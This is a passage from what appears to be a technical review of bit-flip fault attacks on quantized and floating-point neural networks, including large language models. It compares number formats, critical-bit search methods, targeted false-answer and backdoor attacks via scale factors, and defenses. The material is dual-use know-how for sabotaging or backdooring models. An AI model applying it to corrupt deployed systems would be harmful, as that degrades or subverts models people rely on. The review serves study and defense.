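| AttentionBreaker, an evolutionary search on real text | 64 | 0 | 63 |

Choosing weights by size alone almost never worked, which is consistent with the int8 arithmetic. The method looks for weights that do great harm when negated, but an int8 sign flip moves these weights close to zero, a change about half as large as negation. Galil and colleagues also flipped several bits together and scored long written solutions, in which an early mistake can affect everything after it, while Wang and colleagues flipped one bit at a time and checked a single multiple-choice answer.

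The results for the method by Almalky and colleagues are easier to reconcile because the team tested their candidates and kept the best one, so they needed only one very harmful bit. Wang and colleagues found exactly one among the 64 candidates in Llama-2-7B and one in Mistral-7B that cut accuracy by at least half. A high score therefore does not identify a harmful int8 bit without a test run, though the test text need not come from the victim's own task. Almalky and colleagues chose their bits using one public text collection, and the same flips lowered accuracy on all six of their question-answering and reasoning tests.

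The model also matters. In Gemma-2-2B, only the gradient search found any harmful bits. Wang and colleagues suggest that Gemma's activations may be less extreme than those of the other two models, but they did not test this.

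## Does the difference between formats hold in large language models?

In image classifiers, one exponent flip could ruin a float32 network, while an int8 network usually failed only after ten or more chosen flips. Large language models have hundreds of times as many weights, yet a single chosen flip can reduce some int8 models to chance accuracy. The gap between the formats is much narrower in language models when an attacker chooses the bits, but it is still very large for random flips.

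### Seven models in bfloat16 and int8

*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025), from the same team as *TFL*, makes the most direct comparison. It attacks seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights in both formats. Its int8 versions use BitsAndBytes, a software library that converts a model's weight matrices to int8 and leaves small tensors in floating point.

Their attack rules out the flips that make floating point look most dangerous. It flips a bit only if the new weight stays between the smallest and largest weights in its layer, so that a check of the weights would not reveal the flip and the model would not crash on NaN. Their example is a float16 weight of 0.5 in a layer that ranges from −1 to 1. Flipping the top exponent bit would give 32,768, which is out of range, so the largest change allowed is flipping the sign bit, which gives −0.5.

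This rule brings the two formats close together, because the largest change it allows in bfloat16 is only about twice the largest an int8 flip can cause.

To find harmful bits, the attack gives each weight a score:

ImpactScore = |gradient| × largest allowed change

It flips each of the 100 highest-scoring candidates in turn, measures the model's accuracy on 100 questions and keeps the most damaging flip. If accuracy is still above chance, it repeats the search on the damaged model. The search checks each layer's weights from the largest gradient down and stops once no remaining weight could reach the top 100. In Qwen3-14B, it scored only 15,569 of the 14.8 billion weights, and the attack took about 18 minutes on one GPU.

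Guo and colleagues call a bit critical if flipping it alone pushes accuracy below chance. Chance is 25% on MMLU and 50% on SST-2, which involves classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the number of critical bits they found. The int8 columns cover only attacks on the int8 weights.

| Model | MMLU, bfloat16 | MMLU, int8 | SST-2, bfloat16 | SST-2, int8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
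| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53 | 2 | 62 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15 | 2 | 15 | 0 (3 flips needed) |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 2 | 30 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 2 | 37 | 2 |
| Gemma3-12B | 22 | 0 (5 flips needed) | 7 | 0 (7 flips needed) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52 | 2 | 59 | 9 |

In bfloat16, one flip was enough in all 14 cases, and accuracy fell to 0% each time. In int8, one flip was enough in 11 of the 14. The paper counts the other three as failures, but its table shows that they also fell below chance, after three, five and seven flips. The attack was weakest against Gemma3-12B on SST-2, which still scored 43% after seven flips. When the attack could also flip bits in the tensors that BitsAndBytes leaves in floating point, such as normalization weights, one flip was enough in every case.

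The formats differ more clearly in their number of critical bits. On MMLU, the search found 228 in the bfloat16 models and 12 in the int8 models. On SST-2, it found 218 and 44, and 31 of the 44 were in the smallest model.

### How reliable are these counts?

The finding that one flip can be enough is fairly secure. Guo and colleagues report the best of three runs and chose the worst flip using the same 100 questions on which they measured the damage. Both choices exaggerate the typical result, but a drop from 70% to 0% is too large to be an accident of sampling. The damage also carried over to other tasks. Flips found with MMLU questions in bfloat16 versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B reduced accuracy to 0% on SST-2 and on grade-school math problems. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the two models still scored 32% and 41%, above the 25% expected from guessing.

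The number of critical bits is much less certain. On 100 questions, a model that guesses among four options scores 25% on average, plus or minus about four points, so a flip that reduces the model to guessing counts as critical only about half the time. The search also tests only 100 candidates per round, so a count of 2 means that two of the 100 best-ranked weights were critical, and lower-ranked weights may be critical too. For int8 attacks on Llama that use MMLU questions and include the floating-point tensors, the paper gives 4 critical bits in one table and 39 in another. The second table labels the model Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1, so it may be a different model.

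If int8 models do have fewer target bits, the difference matters mainly when the attacker has few flippable memory cells. At 0.01 flippable bits per million, the placement formula from Abumandour and colleagues gives an attacker about a 13% chance of hitting one of 52 target bits, and about a 0.5% chance of hitting one of 2. At the median density, an attacker can almost certainly hit any specific bit, so having fewer targets gives int8 almost no protection.

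Guo and colleagues also assume an attacker who has the model's weights and can compute gradients. Anyone can do this for a model with published weights, but the assumption is much stronger for a model that a company keeps private.

### Better searches need fewer flips

The first attacks on int8 language models needed a few flips instead of one. Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues argued in *AttentionBreaker* (2025) that the gradient search used on image classifiers is too slow and needs too much memory for large models, because it recalculates the gradients after every flip. Their evolutionary search, GenBFA, tries many sets of bits and builds new candidates from the most damaging ones. In an int8 version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three flips reduced MMLU accuracy from 67.3% to 0% and raised perplexity from 12.6 to about 472,000.

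The older gradient search also works on language models when the hardware can run it. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) applied it to eight int8 models, the largest with about 14 billion weights, and raised perplexity above 100 in all of them with 2 to 18 flips. Attacks on image classifiers need about as many flips, although the largest of these language models has more than a thousand times as many weights as a ResNet-18.

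The number of flips needed depends at least as much on the attack method as on the number format. *SBFA* tests the gradient search on Qwen-1.8B in float32. Without the range rule, the search ended with a numerical error after four flips, and the model still had 73% accuracy on SST-2. With the rule, the search took 13 flips to bring accuracy down to 1%, while the ImpactScore search needed one. On Llama in int8, the gradient search with the range rule needed 7 flips on MMLU and 31 on SST-2, and the ImpactScore search again needed one.

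For an int8 weight, ImpactScore ranks bits much as the older search does, since both multiply a gradient by the size of the change in the weight. The older search tries only the top-ranked bit in each layer, while the newer search tests the top 100 in the whole model, even if most are in the same layer. That may be its main advantage, because critical bits cluster. In Llama-3.1-8B, many are in the output matrix of the feed-forward network in layer 1. When Guo and colleagues excluded that matrix, the search still found 18 critical bits, most of them in the corresponding matrix of layer 0.

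However, the comparison between GenBFA's three flips and *SBFA*'s single flip is uneven because the *SBFA* search could also target floating-point tensors in that test, while GenBFA attacked the quantized weights.

### Changing one answer instead of breaking the model

An attacker may want the model to give a particular false answer and otherwise work normally. In *TFL*, Guo and colleagues looked for flips that make a model name the wrong first president of the United States and the wrong highest mountain. They ranked bits with ImpactScore and the same range rule, then re-ranked the top 100 bits to favor flips that did little harm on unrelated questions.

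| Model | Flips in int8 | Flips in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7 | 7 |

These results show no advantage for int8, although the paper's background section describes it as more robust and says that attacks on it usually need more flips. The choice of false answer mattered far more than the format. In the bfloat16 version of Qwen3-8B, plausible wrong answers such as William Henry Harrison and Mount Chimborazo took 4 flips, while names unrelated to the questions took 32.

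The comparison may be weak evidence about int8, though. The attack searched only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for the next word. The researchers loaded their models with the Transformers library, which by default leaves this layer unquantized when it applies BitsAndBytes. If they kept that setting, the flips in the int8 column were also in floating-point weights.

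*TFL* also shows that one flip is not always enough in bfloat16. In its tests, the *SBFA* attack on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B needed two flips in both formats.

### How one bounded change can be fatal

The int8 format limits the error in a weight but not the size of the activation that multiplies it, and a few activations in language models are far larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues found some that were 100,000 times larger than others (*Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, 2024). In Llama-2-7B they occur in only two of the model's internal channels, and only at the first token of the text and at the first period or line break. Their values stay nearly the same whatever the text, and the model relies on them as constant offsets. They also make later tokens attend more to the tokens that carry them. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025),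 they keep almost the same value through most of the model's middle layers.

These properties would make a flip in certain weights unusually harmful. The faulty weight is multiplied by a huge activation in every prompt, and later tokens attend to the token where the error arises, so the error can reach all of them.

Liu and Chen traced such a case in OPT-125M, a small language model with int8 weights. They flipped random bits at a rate of 3 in 10,000, and perplexity rose above 100 in 26 of 500 trials. For some of these trials, they narrowed down the flipped bits until they found single bits that could cause the collapse alone. The traced bits all belonged to weights that multiply the same input channel, whose activation reached about 6, while the surrounding channels mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. An error in one of these weights therefore changes the output at least 30 times as much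 as the same error in a weight for most surrounding channels. A top-bit flip in the example tensor from earlier sections changes a weight by 0.504, which would shift the output by about 3 if the weight multiplies that channel and by at most 0.1 if it multiplies most of the others.

A flip can also do harm by effectively deleting an important weight. Flipping the top bit of a very large int8 weight has nearly the same effect as removing it, and some models have "super weights", single weights that the model cannot do without. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that such weights are critical in the language models OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, but found that removing the largest weights had no effect in some other models. Super weights depend on the activation outliers of each model family, so they cannot be identified by size alone.

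### How strong is the evidence for this explanation?

The link between fatal flips and large activations is well supported in one small model and plausible in larger ones. Liu and Chen tested it further by spreading the large activations over many channels. They multiplied the activations X by a rotation matrix Q and the weights W by its transpose, which leaves the result unchanged apart from rounding:

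XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

Rotating a pair of channels with the values 6 and 0 gives 4.24 and 4.24. Repeating this over 256 channels leaves 0.375 in each, so no weight multiplies a very large number anymore.

They then ran 1,000 trials of random flips on each of four int8 models. Qwen2.5-7B failed in 34 trials without rotation and in none with it. The other three models also never failed with rotation, but they had failed only once or twice without it, so this is weak evidence that rotation helped them. A simpler rotation that treats all channels alike worked equally well. Rotation also spreads out unusually large weights, which lowers the scale and makes every int8 flip smaller. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the effect on activations.

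Wang and colleagues found that a model's critical bit positions remain critical in models built on it. Without a new search, they flipped the positions that AttentionBreaker had chosen in Llama-2-7B in three image-and-text models that other developers had built on it. All 64 flips lowered accuracy by at least half.

The damage in Llama-2-7B resembles the collapse of image classifiers into a single class. After 53 of the 64 flips, the model's most likely next token was the same for more than half of the questions, often a line break or a blank. Perplexity rose from 8.43 to at least 1,000 after 61 of the flips. Only one flip cut MMLU accuracy by half or more, but the model started at 47.1%, so a fall to 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, would be a relative drop of only 47%.

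### Random flips

Quantized language models mostly survive random flips, even at rates far higher than ordinary hardware faults produce. Liu and Chen flipped each bit of the int8 weights with probability 3 in 10,000 and counted a trial as a failure if perplexity exceeded 100.

| Model | Average flips per trial | Failures in 1,000 trials | Fatal bits this would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 million | 2 | about 7 |
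| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 | about 3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 | about 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 | about 115 |

The last column is a rough estimate. If a model has n bits that are each fatal alone, the chance that at least one of them flips is 1 − (1 − 0.0003)^n. Setting this equal to the failure rate gives n. The estimate is too high if some failures came from several flips acting together, and it is imprecise where there were only one or two failures. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate is about one fatal bit in 450 million. *SBFA* needed only one chosen flip to reduce an int8 version of the same model to 0%.

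The estimate for Llama-2-7B conflicts with the results of Wang and colleagues, who found 61 bits in that model that each raised perplexity to at least 1,000. With 61 such bits, about 18 of Liu and Chen's 1,000 trials should have failed, but only one did. Much of the difference probably arises because Wang and colleagues used one quantization scale for each weight matrix, while Liu and Chen used one for each output channel, which limits the effect of a single very large weight. Published int8 models often use the finer scales, so tests with one scale per matrix probably overstate how many fatal bits these models contain.

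Random flips are far more dangerous in bfloat16. Ko and colleagues injected them into the weights and activations of language models. Errors in sign and mantissa bits had no significant effect up to a rate of one bit in 100,000, but errors in exponent bits caused catastrophic failures even at one in a trillion. Liu and Chen's rate was 300 million times the rate that caused these failures. The two experiments are not strictly comparable, since only Ko and colleagues corrupted activations, but a gap this large fits the ranking by Huang and colleagues, which lists quantized integers as the most resilient format and bfloat16 as the least.

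Abumandour and colleagues used far fewer random flips, up to 64, but the worst-hit of their four language models still fell to chance accuracy in 12.5% of runs. Liu and Chen had kept the flips away from scales, embeddings and normalization weights. Tensors outside the 8-bit weights hold less than 0.04% of the bits in Abumandour and colleagues' models, so 64 random flips would hit one of them in at most about 2.5% of runs, too few to account for the 12.5%. Flips in the scales could explain the rest if Abumandour and colleagues counted the scales as part of the 8-bit weights.

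## Which parts of a quantized model are still exposed to large errors?

The bound on int8 errors does not apply to the tensors that an "int8" or "4-bit" model keeps in high precision. In the quantized models that Abumandour and colleagues attacked, these tensors held 0.2% to 9.7% of the parameter bits in the six convolutional networks and less than 0.04% in the four language models.

### What stays in high precision, and why

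A neuron in an integer network multiplies int8 weight codes by int8 activation codes. A single product can exceed 16,000 and a few large ones would overflow a 16-bit integer, so the software adds the products in a 32-bit integer called the accumulator. An increase of 1 in the accumulator represents the weight scale times the activation scale.

The software stores each bias as an int32 code with the same step size as the accumulator, so it can add the two directly. A network has only one bias per channel, so the extra bits take little memory. Rounding the bias to 8 bits would also shift every output of the channel by the same error. The PyTorch framework instead keeps the biases of its quantized layers in floating point.

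Language models also keep their normalization weights in high precision. Each one is a learned gain that multiplies one channel, like a gamma in batch normalization. The official Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 files for llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, store these weights in float32.

| Part | Usual format | What one flip changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | int32 or floating point | every output of one channel |
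| Normalization weight | float32 | one channel, at every token |
| Scale | float32, or 8 bits in some block formats | every weight in a tensor, channel or block |
| Zero point | integer | every value that shares it |

A flip in bit k of a zero point shifts every value that shares it by scale × 2^k in the same direction, so the errors do not cancel as random ones do. The exposed zero points are mainly those of activations, because weights usually have a zero point of 0, which the software need not store.

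### One flip in a bias

Flipping bit k of an int32 bias shifts every output of its channel by 2^k accumulator steps:

change in each output = ± weight scale × activation scale × 2^k

If the example layer, with a weight scale of 0.5/127, receives 8-bit activations between 0 and 6, one activation step is 6/255 and one accumulator step is about 0.000093.

| Flipped bit | Shift of every output in the channel |
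|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00009 |
| 8 | 0.024 |
| 12 | 0.38 |
| 15 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 6.1 |
| 24 | about 1,550 |
| 30 | about 99,000 |

If the layer's outputs also range from 0 to 6, flipping bit 16 or any higher bit of the bias moves the channel by more than its whole range. The software clips the result, so the channel stays at 0 or 6 for nearly every input. Flipping one of bits 16 to 30 drives the channel to 6 if the bias is small and positive, because those bits start as zeros, and to 0 if the bias is small and negative, because they start as ones.

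Whatever the quantization scales, flipping any of the top 17 bits of a 32-bit bias changes the accumulator sum more than any single bit flip in an int8 weight can. A flip changes the weight by at most 128 steps, and the activation it multiplies is at most 255 steps from zero, so the sum changes by at most 128 × 255 = 32,640 accumulator steps. Flipping bit 15 of the bias changes the sum by 32,768 steps, and flipping a higher bit changes it by more.

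Abumandour and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time in each tensor of the six convolutional networks and recorded how much the final scores changed. The squared change from a flip in the median bias tensor was 65 to 12,000 times as large as from a flip in the median int8 tensor, so the typical change was about 8 to 110 times as large.

Without clipping, the ratio would be far larger. By the arithmetic Bacellar and colleagues use for integer weights, one random flip in a B-bit integer causes an average squared change of (4^B − 1)/(3B) squared steps, which is about 2,700 for int8 and 1.9 × 10^17 for int32. Even if every activation were at its maximum, the squared change in the sum from a flip in an int32 bias would be about a billion times that from a flip in an int8 weight. Clipping each layer's output to the int8 range removes most of this excess, but a channel stuck at its limit is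 still a serious error.

Errors from flips in high-precision tensors also spread further than errors from flips in int8 tensors. In ResNet18, a random flip in a high-precision tensor changed 54% of the network's activations by more than a tenth, compared with 1% for a flip in an int8 tensor. The median accuracy loss was 75 points for flips in high-precision tensors and 0 points for flips in int8 tensors.

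### Random flips confined to the high-precision tensors

CoarseHammer, an attack by Abumandour and colleagues, flips random bits only in a quantized model's high-precision tensors: the int32 tensors of convolutional networks, and the normalization weights and attention biases of language models. The attacker needs to know the model's architecture but doesn't need its weights, test data, or gradients, because almost any set of flips in these tensors works.

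Assuming every attempted flip succeeds, CoarseHammer reduced each of the six convolutional networks to chance accuracy within 32 flips in at least 89.8% of runs, and each of the four language models within 64 flips in at least 81.5% of runs. The hardest model to degrade, Qwen2.5-1.5B, took a median of 24 flips, and the hardest convolutional network, ResNet50, took 14. The medians include only successful runs, so they slightly understate the number of flips needed.

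Of the six convolutional networks, only DS-CNN, a tiny network that recognizes spoken words, was also sensitive to random flips spread over all its bits. Its accuracy fell to chance in 33.4% of runs. DS-CNN keeps 9.7% of its bits in int32 tensors, so about three of every 32 random flips land there. A successful CoarseHammer run on the network typically needs only two to four flips.

Random flips in high-precision tensors can do more damage than chosen flips in int8 weights. The gradient search by Rakin and colleagues broke four networks with 6 to 19 flips, while the median successful CoarseHammer run on the same networks needed 2 to 4.

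The results for language models look like those of a very small float32 network. If flips in the top exponent bit were always fatal and all others harmless, 64 random flips in float32 numbers would succeed in 87% of runs, with a median of 18 flips among the successful ones. The experiment's lowest success rate, 81.5%, and highest median, 24, are close to these figures. Most of the damage to language models therefore probably comes from top exponent bits, as it did in unquantized networks. A gain between 1 and 2 would become NaN if that bit flipped, as the batch normalization gains in the U-Net did.

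Lowering the precision of the weights did not protect models against CoarseHammer, because the accumulators, biases and normalization weights stay in high precision. Abumandour and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B in two llama.cpp formats, Q6_K and Q4_K_M, which store most weights in about 6 and 4 bits. CoarseHammer succeeded in 96% of 1,000 runs on each. It also succeeded in 94.6% to 98.7% of runs on ResNet8 and ResNet18 with 6-bit and 4-bit weights. Shrinking the weights also makes a random flip slightly more likely to hit a high-precision value, because those values then make up a larger share of the model's bits.

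Further training does not remove the weakness either. The researchers trained the six convolutional networks for 50 more epochs (passes through the training data) and flipped up to four bits in each epoch. Training changed up to 40.1% of the int8 weights, which would make a list of weight bits chosen beforehand out of date. Four networks still fell to chance accuracy in every run. ResNet18 and ResNet50 recovered some accuracy between flips, but 92% of ResNet18's runs and 44% of ResNet50's reached chance.

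### Defenses that cover only the weights

Many defenses against bit flips do not protect the tensors that CoarseHammer attacks. Abumandour and colleagues list an error-correcting code that does not cover int32 biases, and weight reconstruction, whose designers considered biases and batch normalization weights too small for attackers to hit. Another defense, RADAR, protects the top bits of int8 weights. Clipping activations did not lower CoarseHammer's success rate.

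The rotation that protected int8 language models from random flips also leaves normalization weights unprotected. Liu and Chen explain that they cannot extend it to these weights because rotation mixes the channels, while a normalization layer multiplies each channel by its own gain, so the result depends on which operation comes first. They also exclude scales from their tests.

These tensors are small, so protecting them should take little extra memory. Storing two extra copies of each and taking a majority vote on every bit would add less than 0.08% to the memory of the four language models, though about 19% to that of DS-CNN. The software would have to repeat the vote each time it read the tensors from memory. Some accelerators also reduce the exposure by holding high-precision tensors in on-chip memory, which Rowhammer does not reach.

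### One flip in a scale

A scale multiplies every code that shares it, so one flip in the scale changes all those weights by the same factor. The int8 language models that Liu and Chen tested have one float32 scale per output channel. Flipping exponent bit j of such a scale multiplies or divides every weight in the channel by 2^(2^j).

The example scale of 0.0039 has the exponent field 01110111. Flipping the top bit multiplies all the weights by 2^128. Flipping the next 0, bit 3, multiplies the scale by 256, to about 1.008, and raises the largest weight from 0.5 to 128. The same flip in an ordinary float32 weight could not produce a value of 2 or more. Weights computed from the scale can exceed that limit because the software multiplies the scale by codes as large as 127.

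A flip from 1 to 0 is nearly harmless in a single weight, but in a scale it shrinks every weight in the channel, or in the whole tensor if the tensor has only one scale. Clearing bit 4, 5 or 6 of the example scale divides those weights by at least 65,536, which in effect deletes them. Flipping the scale's sign bit negates all the weights it applies to.

This fits Gongye and Fei's finding that scales are more sensitive than weights. An attacker can also use scales more subtly, to plant a backdoor that makes a model misclassify images containing a trigger pattern the attacker chose. *Your Scale Factors are My Weapon* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Flip-S, which attacks quantized vision transformers, image classifiers built on the same design as language models.

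With 50 flips, the Flip-S backdoor worked on more than 90% of images with the trigger in all five architectures tested, while earlier methods usually stayed below 80%. Flip-S matched or beat the best earlier attack with 8 to 20 times fewer flips. Its 50 flips can't be compared with the number needed to ruin a network, because a backdoor has to leave the model's other answers mostly intact. This requirement also rules out the largest errors in the scale factors, which would break the model for every image.

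Liu and Chen cite this attack and consider existing defenses insufficient against it. Defenses built around a few critical weight bits don't protect against an attacker who changes a scale instead. Extra copies would protect scales too, and would take little memory in models with one scale per channel, but more in formats with a scale for every few dozen weights.

### Block formats with shared scales

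The 4-bit format MXFP4, defined by Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023) in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, stores one scale for every 32 weights. Each 4-bit code stands for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a sign, and no code stands for infinity or NaN. The scale consists of eight exponent bits, so it is always a power of two. According to *Quantifying the Effect of HCLs on a Fixed-Microarchitecture MXFP4 Accelerator* (2026), this gives each block of 32 weights the exponent range of float32, while the largest magnitude a code can represent is only 12 times the smallest nonzero one.

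A flip in one of the 4-bit codes therefore leaves the weight within 6 times the scale, but a flip in the scale can change the block's weights by the same factors as a flip in a float32 exponent. Under the specification, the scale is one quarter of the largest power of two that does not exceed the block's largest weight. For a block whose largest weight is 0.05, the scale is 2^−7, stored as 01111000. Flipping the leading 0 changes the scale to 2^121 and the block's largest weight to about 1.6 × 10^37.

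If the scale code is 11111111, all 32 weights in the block are NaN. A single flip is unlikely to produce this code, because the scale would have to be 1 (01111111) before the flip, and only blocks with weights of 4 or more have that scale. In a block whose largest weight is between 1 and 2, flipping the scale's top bit can push values past the float32 limit, and the specification lets each implementation decide how to handle the overflow.

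An MXFP4 block takes 136 bits, so a random flip has a 1 in 136 chance of hitting the top bit of a scale. In bfloat16, a random flip has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting the top exponent bit of a weight. At a constant fault rate per bit, an MXFP4 model therefore suffers 1/32 as many of these flips as the same model in bfloat16, but each one can enlarge up to 32 weights. Scales make up one bit in 17, so storing two extra copies of every scale would add about 12% to the model's size.

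NVFP4, NVIDIA's variant, divides the job between two scales. NVIDIA's *NVFP4* documentation gives these formulas:

weight = 4-bit value × block scale × tensor scale

tensor scale = largest weight in the tensor / (448 × 6)

block scale = (largest weight in the block / 6) / tensor scale

Each block of 16 weights shares an E4M3 scale, and the whole tensor has a float32 scale. NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* explains that E4M3 improves accuracy because it can represent values between powers of two, so the scale fits each block more closely. The tensor scale is needed because E4M3 has a narrow range.

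The design also happens to limit the damage from bit flips. Combining the last two formulas shows that each block scale equals 448 times the block's largest weight divided by the tensor's largest weight. The block with the largest weight has a scale of 448, the highest finite E4M3 value, so no flip in a block scale can produce a finite weight larger than the tensor's largest one. E4M3 weights scaled to the format's maximum have the same limit and the same exception. Flipping the last mantissa bit of 448 gives NaN, and every tensor has at least one block with that scale.

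The table applies this to a tensor whose largest weight is 0.5. The first two rows cover a block of that tensor whose largest weight is 0.05, a value the formats round slightly.

| Flipped bit | Weights affected | Largest affected weight, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 block scale, top bit | 32 | 0.047 → 1.6 × 10^37 |
| NVFP4 block scale, worst finite flip | 16 | 0.049 → 0.20 |
| NVFP4 block scale of 448, last mantissa bit | 16 | 0.5 → NaN |
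| NVFP4 tensor scale, top exponent bit | whole tensor | 0.5 → 1.7 × 10^38 |

The tensor scale is as vulnerable as any float32 number, and it controls every weight in the tensor. But it is only 32 bits among millions, so a random flip will almost never hit it, and a few spare copies would take up negligible memory.

*From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) simulated faults in a chip that uses block floating point, a related format in which each block of numbers shares one exponent. In memories and buffers, exponent flips caused most of the damage, and mantissa flips rarely caused failures. In the arithmetic units, exponent faults also did much more harm than in ordinary floating point. One wrong exponent rescales every product in the block by the same factor, so the errors add up.

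All the language models tested failed completely once the fault rate exceeded one in 100 million bits per inference. This is strong evidence that a shared exponent is a weak point, but it doesn't show how fragile MXFP4 weights are on their own, because the faults also hit activations and intermediate results.

### Flips in compiled code

A model also depends on the program that runs it, and no number format limits what a bit flip in an instruction does. Deep-learning compilers such as TVM and Glow turn a network into a standalone program whose machine code contains the network's structure, including its loops and the order of its operations. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, studied 16 such programs and found an average of 16,599 bits per program that an attacker could exploit with a single flip. On real memory, their attacks needed an average of 1.4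 flips to reduce a model, including quantized models, to guessing. An earlier version of the paper (2023) reports that previous attacks on weights needed an average of 12.25 to 23.63 flips.

The attacker does not need the weights, because many harmful bits are the same in any two programs with the same network structure. The researchers searched for these bits in models they had compiled themselves, and about 70% of the bits they selected worked on the victim, compared with about 2% for a baseline method.

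In *BITSHIELD*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) give an example of how a single flip can do so much damage. An instruction that copies a number begins with the byte 10001001. Flipping one bit turns it into 11001001, which the processor reads as an instruction to leave the current function. The next byte then means "return", so the function ends before finishing its calculation. If this happens in the last layer, the output may contain only zeros, in which case the network gives the same answer for every image. On average, 81% of the harmful bits they found made a network give one answer for most inputs.

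They flipped every bit in the code of 13 compiled networks, one at a time, and counted those that reduced accuracy to guessing. Three CIFAR-10 networks appear in both full-precision and quantized versions:

| Network | Harmful code bits, full precision | Harmful code bits, quantized |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 12,070 (3.52%) | 15,846 (2.17%) |
| GoogLeNet | 28,926 (2.97%) | 11,588 (0.84%) |
| DenseNet121 | 40,514 (2.79%) | 13,944 (0.52%) |

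The researchers found that the share of harmful bits in code was 1.6 to 5.4 times lower in the quantized versions, and the number of harmful bits fell by more than half in two of the three networks. They still conclude that quantization makes no notable difference to attacks on code. Thousands of harmful bits remain, though, and an attacker needs to flip only one.

Random faults are less likely to hit the code than the weights because the code is much smaller. The quantized ResNet50 has about 729,000 bits of code, while a network of that size has roughly 188 million bits of weights in int8. But a flip that lands in the code of these quantized models has a 0.5% to 2.2% chance of ruining the network. For a random flip in the weights of a float32 VGG16, the estimated chance was at least 1.32%.

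An ordinary checksum does not solve the problem, because one flip can make the program skip the instructions that compare checksums. BITSHIELD makes the check harder to bypass by using the code's checksum as a key to decode numbers that the program uses to detect abnormal behavior in the network. A changed instruction therefore spoils the decoding and raises an alarm. In tests against attackers who knew how the defense worked, it stopped 97.51% of attempts on code and weights. It slowed the model by 2.47% on average. However, it works only for compiled models, and many models run in PyTorch or llama.cpp instead.

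*ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) protects both weights and code by inserting random dummy operations while the model runs. An attacker can no longer predict what each bit will hold, so chosen flips become random ones. This works well for int8 weights, which easily survive random flips. It is much less effective for high-precision tensors, where CoarseHammer succeeds with random flips, and for code, where a single random flip can be fatal.

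## Do 4-bit and 1-bit weights resist flips better than 8-bit weights?

Researchers disagree about whether lowering the precision of a model's weights makes them more robust to bit flips. Lower-precision weights have fewer bits that can flip, but each bit accounts for a larger part of the weight. For 4-bit weights, these two effects nearly cancel. Binary weights, which are all −1 or 1, withstand more deliberately chosen flips than 8-bit weights, but the network loses accuracy. Lowering weight precision also leaves the model's biases, normalization weights and scales as exposed as before.

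### A theory that favors fewer bits

Bacellar and colleagues calculated how far bit flips push a neuron's sum from its correct value on average when each bit flips independently with probability p. For a neuron with inputs xᵢ and B-bit integer weights wᵢ, they derive:

expected squared error = p(1 − p) × (4^B − 1)/3 × Σxᵢ² + p² × (Σxᵢ(1 + 2wᵢ))²

The first term measures the random scatter of the errors. A flip in bit k changes a weight by 2^k steps, and the squares of these changes (1, 4, 16, ...) add up to (4^B − 1)/3 over B bits. The second term measures the average shift, because flips on average move every code toward −1/2, the mean of all two's complement codes. This term contains p², so it matters only at high error rates.

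A flip in a binary weight always changes it by 2, which gives:

expected squared error = 4p(1 − p) × Σxᵢ² + 4p² × (Σxᵢwᵢ)²

Floating-point weights have no comparable limit. Their expected squared size can grow as fast as 2^(2^E), where E is the number of exponent bits.

Bacellar and colleagues use these formulas to rank binary weights as the most resilient format, followed by plain integers, integers with a scale and zero point, and floating point. Scaled integers rank below plain ones because a flip in a shared scale or zero point affects a whole layer.

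Researchers tested networks with one hidden layer of 256 neurons on four small tasks, including recognizing digits and spoken keywords. The floating-point versions fell to chance accuracy when about one bit in 100,000 flipped, while binary versions remained usable up to about one in 1,000. The researchers report that lower precision always gives higher resilience.

The error rate at which a floating-point network fails depends on the network's size. A digit classifier of this shape has about 203,000 weights, so an error rate of one in 100,000 flips the top exponent bit of about two weights. A network with a thousand times as many weights would have the same number of these flips at a thousandth of that rate.

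The number of top-bit flips also explains another of their results. At this error rate, a float32 network with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40% of its accuracy on digits, while one with 64 neurons remained robust. Bacellar and colleagues attribute the difference to the drift term, which grows with the square of the number of inputs. But the wider network has about 813,000 weights and the narrower one about 51,000, so the wider one gets eight top-bit flips on average, compared with half a flip for the narrower one.

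### The scale cancels most of the advantage

The formula for integers counts errors in steps. The factor (4^B − 1)/3 is 21,845 for int8 and 85 for int4, which makes int4 look 257 times better. An int4 step is much larger than an int8 step, however. If the weights range from −R to R and the format divides this range into 2^B equal steps, each step is worth 2R/2^B. Multiplying the step count by the square of this value gives the error in real units. For a small p and an input of 1, the expected squared error per weight is about:

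p × (4R²/3) × (1 − 4^−B)

The result barely depends on the number of bits. Bacellar and colleagues' theorem for scaled integers includes the squared scale, but their argument for lower precision does not account for the scale growing as the number of bits falls.

The last column of the table uses the common scale R/(2^(B−1) − 1), which maps the largest weight to the largest positive code.

| Bits per weight | Squared error at flip rate p | Average squared error per flip | Squared error at flip rate p, common scale |
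|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.333 pR² | 0.167 R² | 1.354 pR² |
| 6 | 1.333 pR² | 0.222 R² | 1.420 pR² |
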